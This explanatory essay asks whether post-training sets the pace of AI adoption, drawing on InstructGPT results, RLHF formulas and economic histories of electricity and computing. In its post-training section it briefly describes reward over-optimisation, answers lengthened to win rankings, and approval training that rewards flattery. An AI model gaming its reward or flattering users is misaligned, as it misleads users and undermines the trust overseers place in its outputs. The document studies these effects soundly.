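# Does post-training set the pace of AI adoption, and with it the timing of safety risks?

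## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that generates text, having learned from a very large body of writing which words tend to follow which. OpenAI began selling access to its model GPT-3 in mid-2020 through an application programming interface (API), which lets one piece of software send requests to another. The people who used GPT-3 directly were therefore mostly building their own products, and the general public used it, if at all, through those products. OpenAI reported in *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) that, nine months after the launch, GPT-3 had more than 300 applications and tens of thousands of developers, and was generating 4.5 billion words a day.

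OpenAI released ChatGPT, its first consumer product, in November 2022, and it spread on a larger scale. By the end of July 2026, OpenAI reported more than a billion active users across its products, primarily ChatGPT, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*. In December 2026, DoNews, relaying Bloomberg in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, reported that ChatGPT alone had over 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying. The basic ability to take a request in ordinary language was not new. OpenAI's Dario Amodei, in a statement on *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, had already said that users could set the model a wide range of tasks by asking in words or giving a few examples.

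One explanation for the delay is how developers train the models. The adoption claim is that post-training, the later stage of training that turns a model into something like an assistant, affects how quickly people and firms adopt AI more than growth in raw capability does. The safety claim is that many risks therefore arrive when models become usable, rather than when the underlying ability first appears in a laboratory.

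A person can accept either claim without the other. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that both benefits and risks arise mainly from deployment, which is most of what the safety claim depends on. But they also think that people, firms and institutions change their habits slowly whatever the models can do. If they are right, post-training does not set the pace of adoption. Someone else could credit post-training with all of ChatGPT's success and still worry most about harms that require only one skilled user.

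### From text predictor to assistant

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large corpus. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that it takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Pre-training produces a "base model", which has absorbed a great deal of information but simply continues whatever text it is given.

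Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) asked Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, about a request to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. Leike said GPT-3 might respond by explaining the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it continues the request as if it were a line on a random web page. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further with human feedback, replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth so everyone could see.

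Post-training can make a model's output more useful even when the base model already gives the right answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answers George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training the same model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Only the second output is in a form that most people would want.

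Post-training covers all the later training by which a developer shapes a model's behaviour. It includes instruction tuning on example answers, learning from human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check. (Reinforcement learning adjusts a model so that outputs that earn a reward become more likely.)

Developers also make models more useful without further training. A scaffold is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working through a task. An agent is a model in a scaffold that takes a series of actions towards a goal with limited human input. A chatbot asked to plan a trip returns an itinerary, while an agent with a web browser and a payment card could also book the flights, and might buy the wrong ticket by mistake. Scaffolds complicate the adoption claim because a product may become easier to use when its developer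 improves the software around an unchanged model.

### Raw capability and usability

In the adoption claim, "raw capability" means what a model can do when skilled people get the best performance out of it, however much effort that takes. "Usability" means how much of that capability an ordinary user gets with ordinary effort. GPT-3 had considerable raw capability but poor usability, because customers could get it to perform tasks only by carefully engineering the prompt, which is the text a user gives a model.

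In an early measurement of the difference, reported in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), paid labellers preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to answers from GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Labellers still preferred InstructGPT models when the researchers added a prefix to GPT-3's prompts to get it to follow instructions, and those who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. The prompts came from people already using the API, so the test shows what suited existing customers, not whether newcomers would have signed up. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the research paper on InstructGPT, concludes more generally that a larger model is not inherently better at doing what its user wants.

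Usability depends on reliability as well as ease of instruction. An average score is a poor guide to how reliable a model is at the particular task a user faces, which *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) treats as the relevant quantity. People may avoid a tool that would help them with many tasks because they fear a rare but catastrophic failure, or they may adopt it and delegate the wrong tasks to it. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evaluation gap", in which systems perform well in tests before release but less well in real conditions.

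A capability overhang is a gap between what existing models can do and what people use them for. It builds up where usability falls short of raw capability, or where people have not discovered what a model can do. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines the overhang slightly differently, by the value that people, businesses and countries capture, and reports that the typical power user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power as the typical user. That ratio shows how unevenly people use the product, but it does not measure the overhang, because using more computing power is not the same as getting more value. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in heavier use. Still, if the overhang is large, adoption could go on rising for years with no new raw capability, and risks that depend on use would rise with it.

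The two terms would be easy to keep apart if post-training only brought out abilities the model had already gained in pre-training. OpenAI took roughly that view in 2022, when it described the InstructGPT method as a way to "unlock" what GPT-3 could already do. Its reason was that the method used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training. Lambert calls this the elicitation interpretation and compares the base model to the chassis of a racing car, since a good team can make the car much faster over a season without replacing the chassis. OLMoE Instruct, a small open model, rose from 35 to 48 on an average of popular benchmarks after its developers changed only the post-training.

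Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks complicates the elicitation interpretation. Lambert now thinks the interpretation is likely to hold only for lighter post-training, because developers of leading models devote a growing share of their compute to post-training. Researchers disagree about what the extra compute achieves. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) cites some studies that report genuine improvement on the base model, and others that find that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens the model's existing tendencies and that sampling cleverly from the base model can do as well or better. It also gives a theoretical limit: when the reward depends only on the final outcome, a post-training method may in the worst case need exponentially many checks of its answers to improve much on the base model.

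Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the dispute has no general answer because the result depends on the state of the base model. Qu proposes measuring whether the model produces any complete, correct solutions in a feasible number of sampled attempts, and whether it can perform each component skill separately. If the model already produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning amplifies them. If it has the component skills but does not put them together, the obstacle is combining them. If it lacks the skills, it must first acquire them. Qu studied this scheme on artificial tasks with three small models, so it is better treated as a way to frame the question than as a finding about commercial systems.

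This creates a risk that both sides of the debate over the adoption claim will count the same case as evidence. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to improve a coding model, and many customers adopt it. Supporters of the claim could cite the case because the gain came from post-training, and opponents could cite it because the model had learned to do something new. A workable rule is to count the gain as usability if skilled users could have got the same work out of the earlier model with enough effort. Otherwise it counts as raw capability, even though it came from post-training.

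### Four dates

People arguing about whether AI has arrived "quickly" often conflate four dates: when a capability exists, when a developer releases it, when people use it widely, and when harm occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar distinction between invention (new methods such as language models), innovation (products built on them), adoption (the decision to use one) and diffusion (the wider social process by which use spreads). Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate the sequence with language models, an AI code editor, individuals making simple apps with it, and extreme personalisation of software.

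The history of instruction-following shows how much time can pass between a model's first attempts at a capability, post-training for it, and wide adoption. In 2020 GPT-3 could attempt tasks that a user described in words. OpenAI put an early InstructGPT model on its API in January 2021 and made InstructGPT the default there a year later. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, nearly two years after the first commercial use of a model with this kind of post-training. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users in February 2025. The delay between the early InstructGPT model and ChatGPT is hard to explain if post-training alone drove adoption.

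Harm can occur at different points in the order. Some failures come to light only through use. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", behaved erratically in long conversations, and Narayanan and Kapoor infer that its developers had not expected conversations to last more than a few turns. But a criminal can misuse a model on the day of its release, and companies run some systems internally before anyone outside has access. The safety claim is, more exactly, that for many risks the date of harm tracks the date of wide use more closely than the date the capability first existed. Wide use is linked to harm by exposure, which here means the amount of use and the authority given to models in that use. Through exposure, a failure or misuse can cause harm. OpenAI warned in 2022 that training models to follow instructions might also make them more susceptible to misuse.

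### How many people, and how much

"Wide use" can refer to the share of people who use AI or to how intensively they use it. The Next Web estimated in mid-2026 that roughly one in eight people online opened ChatGPT in a given week, a figure that counts someone who asks for one recipe the same as someone who works with it all day. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use made up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. These percentages are old, but the gap between them shows how much the choice of measure matters.

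People can also come to use AI more often, and for more kinds of task, after they start. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people on individual plans sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The count of kinds of task is cumulative, so it could not have fallen.

*How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's own records to separate the two kinds of growth among organisations. It measures output in tokens, the small chunks of text that a model generates. Total output from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product, grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Output at firms that had adopted it by June 2025 grew nearly fourfold. Total output therefore rose by about six times its starting amount, and existing customers supplied about three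 of those six, or half the increase. A count of customers would have missed that half. Tokens are an imperfect measure too, since longer answers raise the total even if people give the model no more work.

The distinction applies to both claims. Post-training might explain why a person first tries a chatbot, while how much a firm uses one might depend on its willingness to reorganize its work. Exposure depends heavily on intensity of use. A thousand people asking idle questions may create less exposure than one company that lets an agent change its records.

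### What "sets the pace" has to mean

The claim that post-training sets the pace of AI adoption is stronger than the undisputed claim that it helps adoption. It is testable only if it means that improving post-training alone would speed adoption more than improving any other single factor. The other factors are raw capability, price, organisational change and regulation. The factors have no common unit, so the comparison needs steps of similar size, such as a typical year's progress in each.

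Even then, the answer depends on how the factors combine. If adoption were proportional to raw capability multiplied by usability, a 10% gain in either would raise adoption by 10%, and neither would set the pace. The claim requires an imbalance, such as a bottleneck, where one factor is so scarce that improving the others does little to raise adoption.

Thresholds can have a similar effect. *The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) models a worker who divides limited time and attention between doing tasks unaided and supervising an AI tool. The worker adopts the tool once its strengths are valuable enough in that worker's job. A small improvement in the tool can greatly change usage among workers near that point without affecting other workers' choices. Usability could therefore have set the pace for the public in 2022 without setting it for hospitals or banks in 2026. The adoption claim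 is probably too strong if it covers every user and every year.

The word "alone" also matters. The cleanest test would be to offer people two versions of a product with the same base model, interface and price but different post-training, and compare how much they use each. A second test would keep the post-training recipe the same and change the base model. Such comparisons are rare because developers tend to change several things at once.

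A separate question is whether others would have done the same work if the original researchers had not. Paul Christiano, who helped to develop learning from human feedback, thinks in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that someone else would probably have applied the method to language models. If no one had, he thinks the most likely reason would be that cruder alternatives worked as well. His view bears on how much one group of researchers sped up events, but leaves open whether usability, however developers achieved it, sets the pace of adoption.

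Price is simpler to compare, because a company can change it without changing the model. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the low-cost version of its then-newest model, by 80%. If use of Luna rose more after that cut than use typically rises after a year of post-training improvements, the adoption claim would be wrong for Luna's customers.

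## How complementary inventions govern the spread of a general-purpose technology

Customers still have work to do before they benefit from a cheaper or better model. Economists have studied that work most closely in the histories of steam power, electricity and computers, which they call general-purpose technologies. Ding and Dafoe (2021) write in *Engines of Power* that economists and economic historians largely agree on three defining traits. The technology keeps improving, it spreads to many users and many purposes, and much of its benefit depends on changes in other technologies. Almost every industry uses screws, but they don't qualify because everyone uses them for the same purpose, to fasten things.

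The third trait matters most for the adoption claim. A complementary innovation is an invention, skill or reorganisation that raises the value of another technology and gains value from it. For example, electric motors made it practical to lay out a factory on one floor, and the new layout made motors more valuable. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg built the standard economic model of such pairs in 1995. They describe general-purpose technologies as "opening up new opportunities rather than offering complete, final solutions", in a passage quoted in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

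### A supplier and its users

The model has one supplier, such as a maker of motors or microchips, and many sectors that use its product. The supplier chooses its product's quality, z, and each sector chooses how far to develop its own technology, T. For a factory, T would include the layout, machine tools and working methods that it builds around electric motors.

If we leave aside the price that the supplier charges, a sector chooses T to make the following as large as possible:

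V(z, T) − C(T)

Here V is the value the sector gets and C is what it spends on developing its own technology. The central assumption is that a higher z raises the value of an extra unit of T. Each sector therefore invests more in its own technology when the supplier improves its product, so the sector's response function, T = R(z), slopes upwards.

The supplier has a response function too, z = S(T₁, T₂, … Tₙ), where n is the number of using sectors. It also slopes upwards, because sectors that have built more around the technology will buy more of it and pay more for improvements. The market settles where each side is responding best to the other.

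At that point both sides invest less than would be best for the two together, because neither collects all the gain from its own investment. Factories that buy a better motor keep part of the gain from it, and the motor maker benefits from better factories through higher sales. Economists call this a vertical externality because it runs along the supply chain.

Users also create a horizontal externality for one another. If printers buy more motors, the supplier has more reason to improve them, which also benefits textile mills. But printers ignore the mills' gain when they decide how much to invest, so they invest too little. The users' and supplier's shortfalls reinforce each other because low T gives the supplier less reason to raise z, and low z gives users less reason to raise T.

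### Better technology or cheaper adaptation

The simple case below compares an improvement in the technology with a fall in the cost of making it useful. Its formulas and numbers are illustrative and do not come from data.

Suppose a user gets value azT, where a measures how much the technology can do for that user's kind of work. The user's own development costs cT²/2, so each further unit of T costs more than the last. An extra unit adds az in value and cT in cost, and the user stops where the two are equal, at T = az/c. The user's surplus, value minus cost, is then a²z²/(2c).

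| Case | T chosen | Value | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (a = z = c = 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Capability doubles (z = 2) | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Cost of making it useful halves (c = 0.5) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of making it useful falls to a quarter (c = 0.25) | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Doubling z and halving c have the same effect on how far the user develops its own technology, but doubling z quadruples the surplus, while halving c only doubles it. For small changes, the surplus grows by about twice the percentage rise in z plus the percentage fall in c. If post-training only cut c, it would have to cut c more than twice as fast as capability rose to add more to the surplus than the rise in capability did.

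This advantage for capability depends on the formula chosen. If value rose with the square root of z, so that each gain in capability was worth less than the one before, doubling z and halving c would raise the surplus equally. If the existing technology already met a user's needs, a higher z would add nothing and only a lower c would help. The example is therefore most useful for showing what someone would have to measure to settle the adoption claim.

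It also shows how underinvestment arises. Suppose the supplier collects half the value as its fee. At the starting point, the user then keeps only half of what each unit of T brings in, so it chooses T = 0.5 instead of 1. Value falls to 0.5 and cost to 0.125, so their joint surplus is 0.375 instead of 0.5. A lower fee would encourage the user to invest more but give the supplier less reason to improve z. AI developers who charge by the token face a similar trade-off, since a customer who builds more on the model pays more.

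### Why adoption can jump

Many decisions about technology are closer to yes or no. Suppose a firm must first pay a fixed cost F, perhaps for a security review and staff training, and adopts only if its surplus would at least cover that cost. The firm then adopts if

a ≥ √(2cF)/z

Firms differ in a because the same technology is worth more in some kinds of work than in others. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a follows a bell curve with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, that z is 1 and F is 0.5, and that c starts at 1.46. About 2% of firms adopt. If c then falls by about 17% four times in a row, the share of adopters rises to 16%, then 50%, 82% and 96%.

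The second and third cuts each bring in about a third of all firms, although they are no larger in percentage terms than the first and fourth. A 10% rise in z or a 17% fall in F would move the threshold exactly as far as one of these cuts in c. The technology gets easier to use at a steady rate, but someone who saw only the adoption figures might infer a breakthrough halfway through. A sudden rise in use, including the one after ChatGPT's release, therefore cannot by itself show that the latest improvement was large, or what kind it was.

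### Electric motors in factories

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and manufacturers probably first used electricity to drive machinery a year later, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983). Most factories kept their steam engines for the rest of the century. Faster, Please's *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* cites figures from a 1990 article by the economic historian Paul David showing that, at the turn of the century, electric motors accounted for less than 5% of the mechanical drive in factories and only 3% of homes used electric lighting. Electricity's share of factory power rose to just over 50% in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929, as David and Wright report.

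Installing the motor was the easy part of electrifying a factory. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop a whole room. The first factories to electrify usually kept the shafts and belts and replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Engineers later divided machines into groups, each with its own motor and short shaft ("group drive"), and eventually gave every machine its own motor ("unit drive").

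Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy by itself, as Ding and Dafoe note. With unit drive, where each machine had its own motor, manufacturers no longer had to arrange machines in rows beneath a shaft. They could put up lighter, single-storey buildings, place machines in the order of the work, and change one department without shutting down the rest.

Productivity growth in US manufacturing rose soon afterwards. Output relative to the labour and capital used had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades, but it grew by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. The acceleration reached 13 of the 14 major industry groups, so a few industries cannot account for it.

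David and Wright attribute the slow adoption of electricity before the 1920s largely to manufacturers' existing steam-powered factories, which were not worth scrapping while they still worked. They also point to a substantial fall in the real price of power around 1914 to 1917 and a strong investment climate in the 1920s. The end of mass immigration from Europe also made labour more expensive, and real industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. The history supports the view that factories had to reorganise before they gained much from electricity, but because these changes came so close together, it cannot show how much of the delay reorganisation caused.

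The order in which industries adopted motors fits the threshold model fairly well. Printers and makers of clothing and textiles were among the first, because they particularly valued cleanliness and steady speed. In 1889 printing and publishing had more than a quarter of the electric motor capacity in manufacturing.

### Business computing in the 1990s

Computers are a closer and better-measured comparison with AI. In *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (1996), Bresnahan and Greenstein studied what happened when large organisations could replace their mainframes, the big central computers that ran payrolls, bank accounts and reservation systems. The alternative was "client/server" computing, which divided the work between personal computers and shared machines called servers. It promised the power of a mainframe with the ease of use of a personal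 computer.

By the late 1980s many technologists expected a quick switch away from mainframes. Bresnahan and Greenstein expected organisations with the most complex systems to be slow to switch, because they had the most work to do to fit a general technology to their own needs. They called this work "co-invention". One popular theory held instead that these organisations would move first, since their staff were the most frustrated with mainframes and had the most to gain from something easier to use.

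The study covered 12,545 establishments that used a mainframe in 1989, close to 60% of all such users in the United States. By the end of 1994, 7,515 of them (60%) had begun to invest in server hardware, by the broader of the study's two definitions. The surveys recorded only 1,857 (15%) as having retired their last mainframe. The true figure could be higher, because 2,549 establishments closed, moved their computing elsewhere or stopped answering the survey. Many organisations would also have had good reason to keep using a mainframe until it wore out, whatever the cost of co-invention.

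Differences between establishments provide better evidence than these totals. Bresnahan and Greenstein used the share of important software that an establishment had written itself as an indicator of how unusual its needs were. Where applications were complex, a 25-percentage-point increase in that share lengthened the expected wait before the first server by 10% to 15%. Where they were simple, the same increase lengthened the wait by less than 3%, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. The increase did not measurably delay the retirement of the last mainframe in either setting.

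That last result fits better with staff needing time to work out how to rewrite their software than with computing departments resisting the new system to protect their own jobs. Resistance should have delayed the end of the switch as well as the start, whereas staff who had worked out the rewriting could go ahead. The researchers preferred this explanation only weakly on the evidence for in-house software, but they concluded overall that "users' activities determine the pace and the nature of gains to information technology".

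Two other details of the study are relevant to AI. Hardware typically accounted for only a fifth to a quarter of a central computing budget, so cheaper machines left most of the cost of computing unchanged. Most of the growth in server capacity came from establishments that already had servers. Existing customers accounted for a smaller share of ChatGPT Enterprise's growth.

### The productivity J-curve

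Co-invention can also distort the statistics that people use to judge a new technology. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). In an earlier version, quoted in IWB Blog's *The Economic Impact of Historically Transformative Technologies* (2019), they argue that realising a general-purpose technology's potential requires "larger intangible and often unmeasured investments" and a rethinking of how firms organise production. Intangible investments such as staff training and redesigned procedures can bring returns for years, but national accounts often record only the cost and miss the lasting asset.

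Suppose 100 workers make 100 units a year, and their firm moves ten of them to redesigning its procedures around a new technology. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten workers are building something of lasting value. The next year, all 100 work in production and make 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third from the previous year, although the new procedures are only 20% more productive than the original ones. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

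Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official measure after adjusting for intangible investments related to computer hardware and software. In an earlier model, from Helpman and Trajtenberg's *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, productivity grows slowly or even falls until enough complementary inputs exist to make the new technology profitable. This dip does not depend on faulty measurement.

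Weak productivity figures are therefore compatible with rapid adoption of a technology, but equally compatible with firms spending heavily on reorganisation that will never recover its cost. The J-curve is a reason not to dismiss a technology early on, but a dip in productivity is not evidence that a rise will follow.

### Is generative AI a general-purpose technology?

Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, has some of the traits of a general-purpose technology. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (2026), Baily, Byrne and colleagues assess whether it is widely used, leads to further inventions and keeps improving. Surveys they cite of firms and workers suggest wide but uneven use. As evidence of improvement, they cite better training methods and a fall of about 24% a year in the price of computing power on graphics chips between 2007 and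 2024.

Their examples of further inventions include ChatGPT, which they class as an interface to OpenAI's models, along with assistants inside office software, links between AI and robots, and agents that write code or handle medical paperwork. They find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI is a general-purpose technology. They also think it may be an "invention in the method of invention", one that makes research more productive.

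*Generative AI at the Crossroads*, an earlier working paper by the same four economists (2025), sets out the possibilities by comparing generative AI with the light bulb, the dynamo and the microscope. A light bulb raises productivity growth only until everyone has one. A dynamo, which generates electricity, keeps prompting new inventions in the industries that use it, and a microscope speeds up discovery.

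Baily and colleagues give several reasons for caution. Firms may not make the organisational changes that generative AI needs. Earlier kinds of AI were adopted mainly by firms that needed few such changes, often because they had been digital from the start. Returns can also take decades. Engineers had the transistor and the fundamentals of computer design by the end of the 1940s, but the surge in productivity that economists attribute to information technology came about fifty years later. Generative AI may also only replace the fading contribution of earlier digital technologies, in which case growth would continue at its usual rate.

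A weakness of their list of further inventions as evidence is that most of the products come from AI developers and other technology companies (OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic). In Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's model, the spread of a technology depends most on inventions by the sectors that use it. A new office assistant from Microsoft shows that suppliers expect demand, but it is weaker evidence that an insurer has found a better way to process claims.

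The term "general-purpose technology" is also applied loosely. David and Wright worried in 1999 that the concept "may be getting out of hand", because other scholars had extended it to lasers, the factory system and chemical engineering. Whether AI qualifies depends heavily on what researchers count. An earlier study, *Deep learning, deep change?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2018), found that deep learning, the technique behind today's models, fitted the definition because it had grown quickly, spread to new fields and had an impact there. But the evidence came mainly from computer science papers, and researchers can take up a technique well before firms gain anything from it.

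In a paper first posted in 2023, Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock estimated what share of US work tasks a language model could make at least twice as fast without loss of quality. The share was about 15% with access to a model alone, and between 47% and 56% with software built on top of the model. These were judgements about what was technically possible, made with the models of early 2023 in mind, and much of the software did not yet exist. Baily and colleagues, citing later research, warn that such measures are highly sensitive to their assumptions. Even so, the gap suggests that complementary software could matter more than direct access to the model.

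### Where post-training belongs

In the worked example, a gain in usability, such as better instruction-following, mostly lowers c. A gain in raw capability raises z, even when it comes from post-training. Post-training may do both at once, and a version especially suited to one industry, such as a model trained for coding, could also raise that industry's a.

Baily and colleagues instead class instruction tuning and learning from human feedback as improvements to the core technology, and ChatGPT's interface as a further invention built on it. This makes sense if inventions are sorted by who does the work, since the supplier carries out the training. But what changes for the user matters more for the adoption claim, and by that standard both the interface and instruction tuning belong mainly under c.

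The cost c also has two parts, which are the cost of getting the model to do what the user wants and the cost of rearranging data, procedures and responsibilities around it. Post-training mainly affects the first. If that part makes up 90% of c for someone who wants help with a letter, halving it cuts c by 45% and raises that person's surplus by 82%. If it makes up only 20% of c for a hospital, halving it raises the hospital's surplus by 11%, and eliminating it raises the surplus by just 25%. These percentages are again invented, but the difference between the two users is realistic. It would explain how post-training could set the pace of adoption among individuals without doing so among large organisations.

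The strongest reason to expect AI to spread faster than electricity is that a supplier can do this part of the work once for everyone. Each factory owner had to redesign a factory, but a developer can post-train a model and offer it to every customer on the same day. This also reduces the horizontal externality, because customers no longer each have to discover how to get good answers. Old equipment is less of an obstacle too. Manufacturers delayed electrification because they would have had to abandon working plants, whereas a firm that already has computers and an internet connection can try a chatbot without scrapping anything. Past technologies also followed different timetables. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that electricity was more broadly adopted than information technology, and that the productivity slowdown was stronger in the computer era.

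But the mainframe study casts doubt on whether a better product from the supplier will be enough. Client/server computing was attractive largely because it was easier to use, yet it spread slowly through large organisations. Bresnahan and Greenstein found that tools on the open market could not easily lower the cost of co-invention where applications were complex or unusual. A post-trained model is such a tool, and even if it follows instructions very well, an insurer must still decide which claims it can approve, connect it to old databases and settle who is responsible for mistakes.

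AI could also reduce some of this second cost. Much of the work that delayed the switch from mainframes was rewriting software that organisations had built for themselves. Baily and colleagues note that programmers can now hand tasks such as debugging and restructuring code to tools like Anthropic's Claude Code. If post-training makes such agents reliable enough to do the rewriting, it would cut a cost that earlier suppliers had to leave to their customers. Organisations would still have to make decisions about authority and responsibility, which may take longer than the programming.

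Rapid improvement can also give firms a reason to wait. Klinger and colleagues point out that when a general-purpose technology changes quickly and unpredictably, both potential adopters and those who would supply the skills and infrastructure it needs may follow a "wait-and-see" strategy. A firm that expects next year's model to need much less integration work may sensibly put off this year's project. Better post-training could then lead more of the firm's employees to try AI while delaying the investment needed to bring AI into its main operations.

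## How post-training turns a text predictor into a usable assistant

The user of a base model has to write a prompt that the model will continue in the right way, check the output, split large jobs into manageable pieces and supervise each step. Instruction tuning, preference learning and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks each remove part of this work.

### Learning from example answers

Instruction tuning trains a base model on requests paired with good answers, so that it answers a request instead of continuing it. As Lambert describes it, the developer first puts every example into a fixed format called a chat template, which uses markers to separate the developer's standing instructions, the user's messages and the assistant's replies. When a user later sends a question, software adds the same markers and ends with the one that opens the assistant's turn, so the most likely continuation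 is an answer. Each example also ends with a marker, so the model learns to end its replies.

The training objective is the same as in pre-training, except that it covers only the answer. For a request x and an example answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the developer adjusts the model to make this loss as small as possible:

L = −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here π is the probability the model assigns to each token of the example answer, given the request and the answer's earlier tokens. The loss falls as those probabilities rise.

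Instruction tuning mainly spares users from writing elaborate prompts. To give InstructGPT a fair comparison, two OpenAI researchers each spent an hour with GPT-3, looking for the best text to put in front of every request. The text they chose improved GPT-3's answers considerably, but labellers still preferred answers from an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3.

The training examples have to resemble what users want. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* compared GPT-3 tuned on about 13,000 prompts from labellers and API customers with versions tuned on roughly a million examples from FLAN and T0, which are collections of academic language tasks rewritten as instructions. The FLAN and T0 versions did slightly worse than the first model, and about as well as untuned GPT-3 given a well-chosen prompt. Academic datasets favour classification and question answering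 because these tasks are easy to score, but they made up only about 18% of what customers did. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

Imitation also has limits. The model learns to reproduce one answer to each request but isn't shown what a worse answer looks like. And a person or another model has to produce a good answer first.

### Learning from comparisons

Recognising the better of two answers is often easier than writing an ideal one. In preference learning, people compare answers to the same request, and the developer trains a "reward model" to predict their choices. The reward model is usually a language model altered to output a single score, r.

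The standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. For each pair that a labeller has judged, with a winning answer y_w and a losing answer y_l, the developer minimises:

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

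If the reward model scores the preferred response two points higher than the other, the loss is 0.13. If it scores the preferred response two points lower, the loss is 2.13, so training concentrates on the pairs the model gets badly wrong.

The language model then writes answers to new requests, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer maximises the average of:

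r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

π₀ is the model as it stood before this stage. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from it, and β sets how strong the penalty is. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Suppose the starting model gives a clear answer 10% of the time and a rambling one otherwise, and the clear answer scores one point higher. The share of clear answers rises to 23% with β at 1, to 45% with β at 0.5, and to more than 99.9% with β at 0.1.

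The reward model only estimates what people like. If a low β lets the language model drift far enough, it produces text unlike anything the labellers compared, and some of that text gets high scores by mistake. Researchers call this over-optimisation. Early preference training also tended to lengthen answers for marginal gains in the rankings, and training on approval can reward flattery.

Since 2023 many developers have used a simpler method, direct preference optimisation. *Large Language Models Post-training* (Tie, 2025) describes it as a way to bypass the separate reward model. The method makes the preferred answer more likely, and the rejected one less likely, than they were under the starting model. This makes preference learning cheaper, but the results still depend on the quality of the comparisons.

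### InstructGPT in 2022

OpenAI combined instruction tuning and preference learning in InstructGPT. It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after testing how well they could identify harmful outputs and respond to sensitive prompts. The contractors wrote example answers, then ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 further prompts. Ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons. The final stage, reinforcement learning, used another 31,000 prompts and needed no human labels because a reward model trained on the rankings scored the answers.

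In the best-known result, labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a helpful prompt prefix. The 71% figure better measures what training added for users skilled at prompting.

InstructGPT also reduced the need to check answers, though it did not remove it. On tasks such as summarising a document, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, 21% of its answers included made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT could also follow some instructions in French and answer questions about computer code, although more than 96% of its training data was in English and little of it was code.

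The training lowered the model's scores on tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), common sense (HellaSwag) and French-to-English translation. The researchers called this an "alignment tax" and worried that customers would choose less well-behaved models to avoid it. They recovered most of the losses by mixing ordinary pre-training text into the reinforcement learning, which worked better than a stronger drift penalty. Even with the mixture, InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3 on DROP, translation and a later version of SQuAD.

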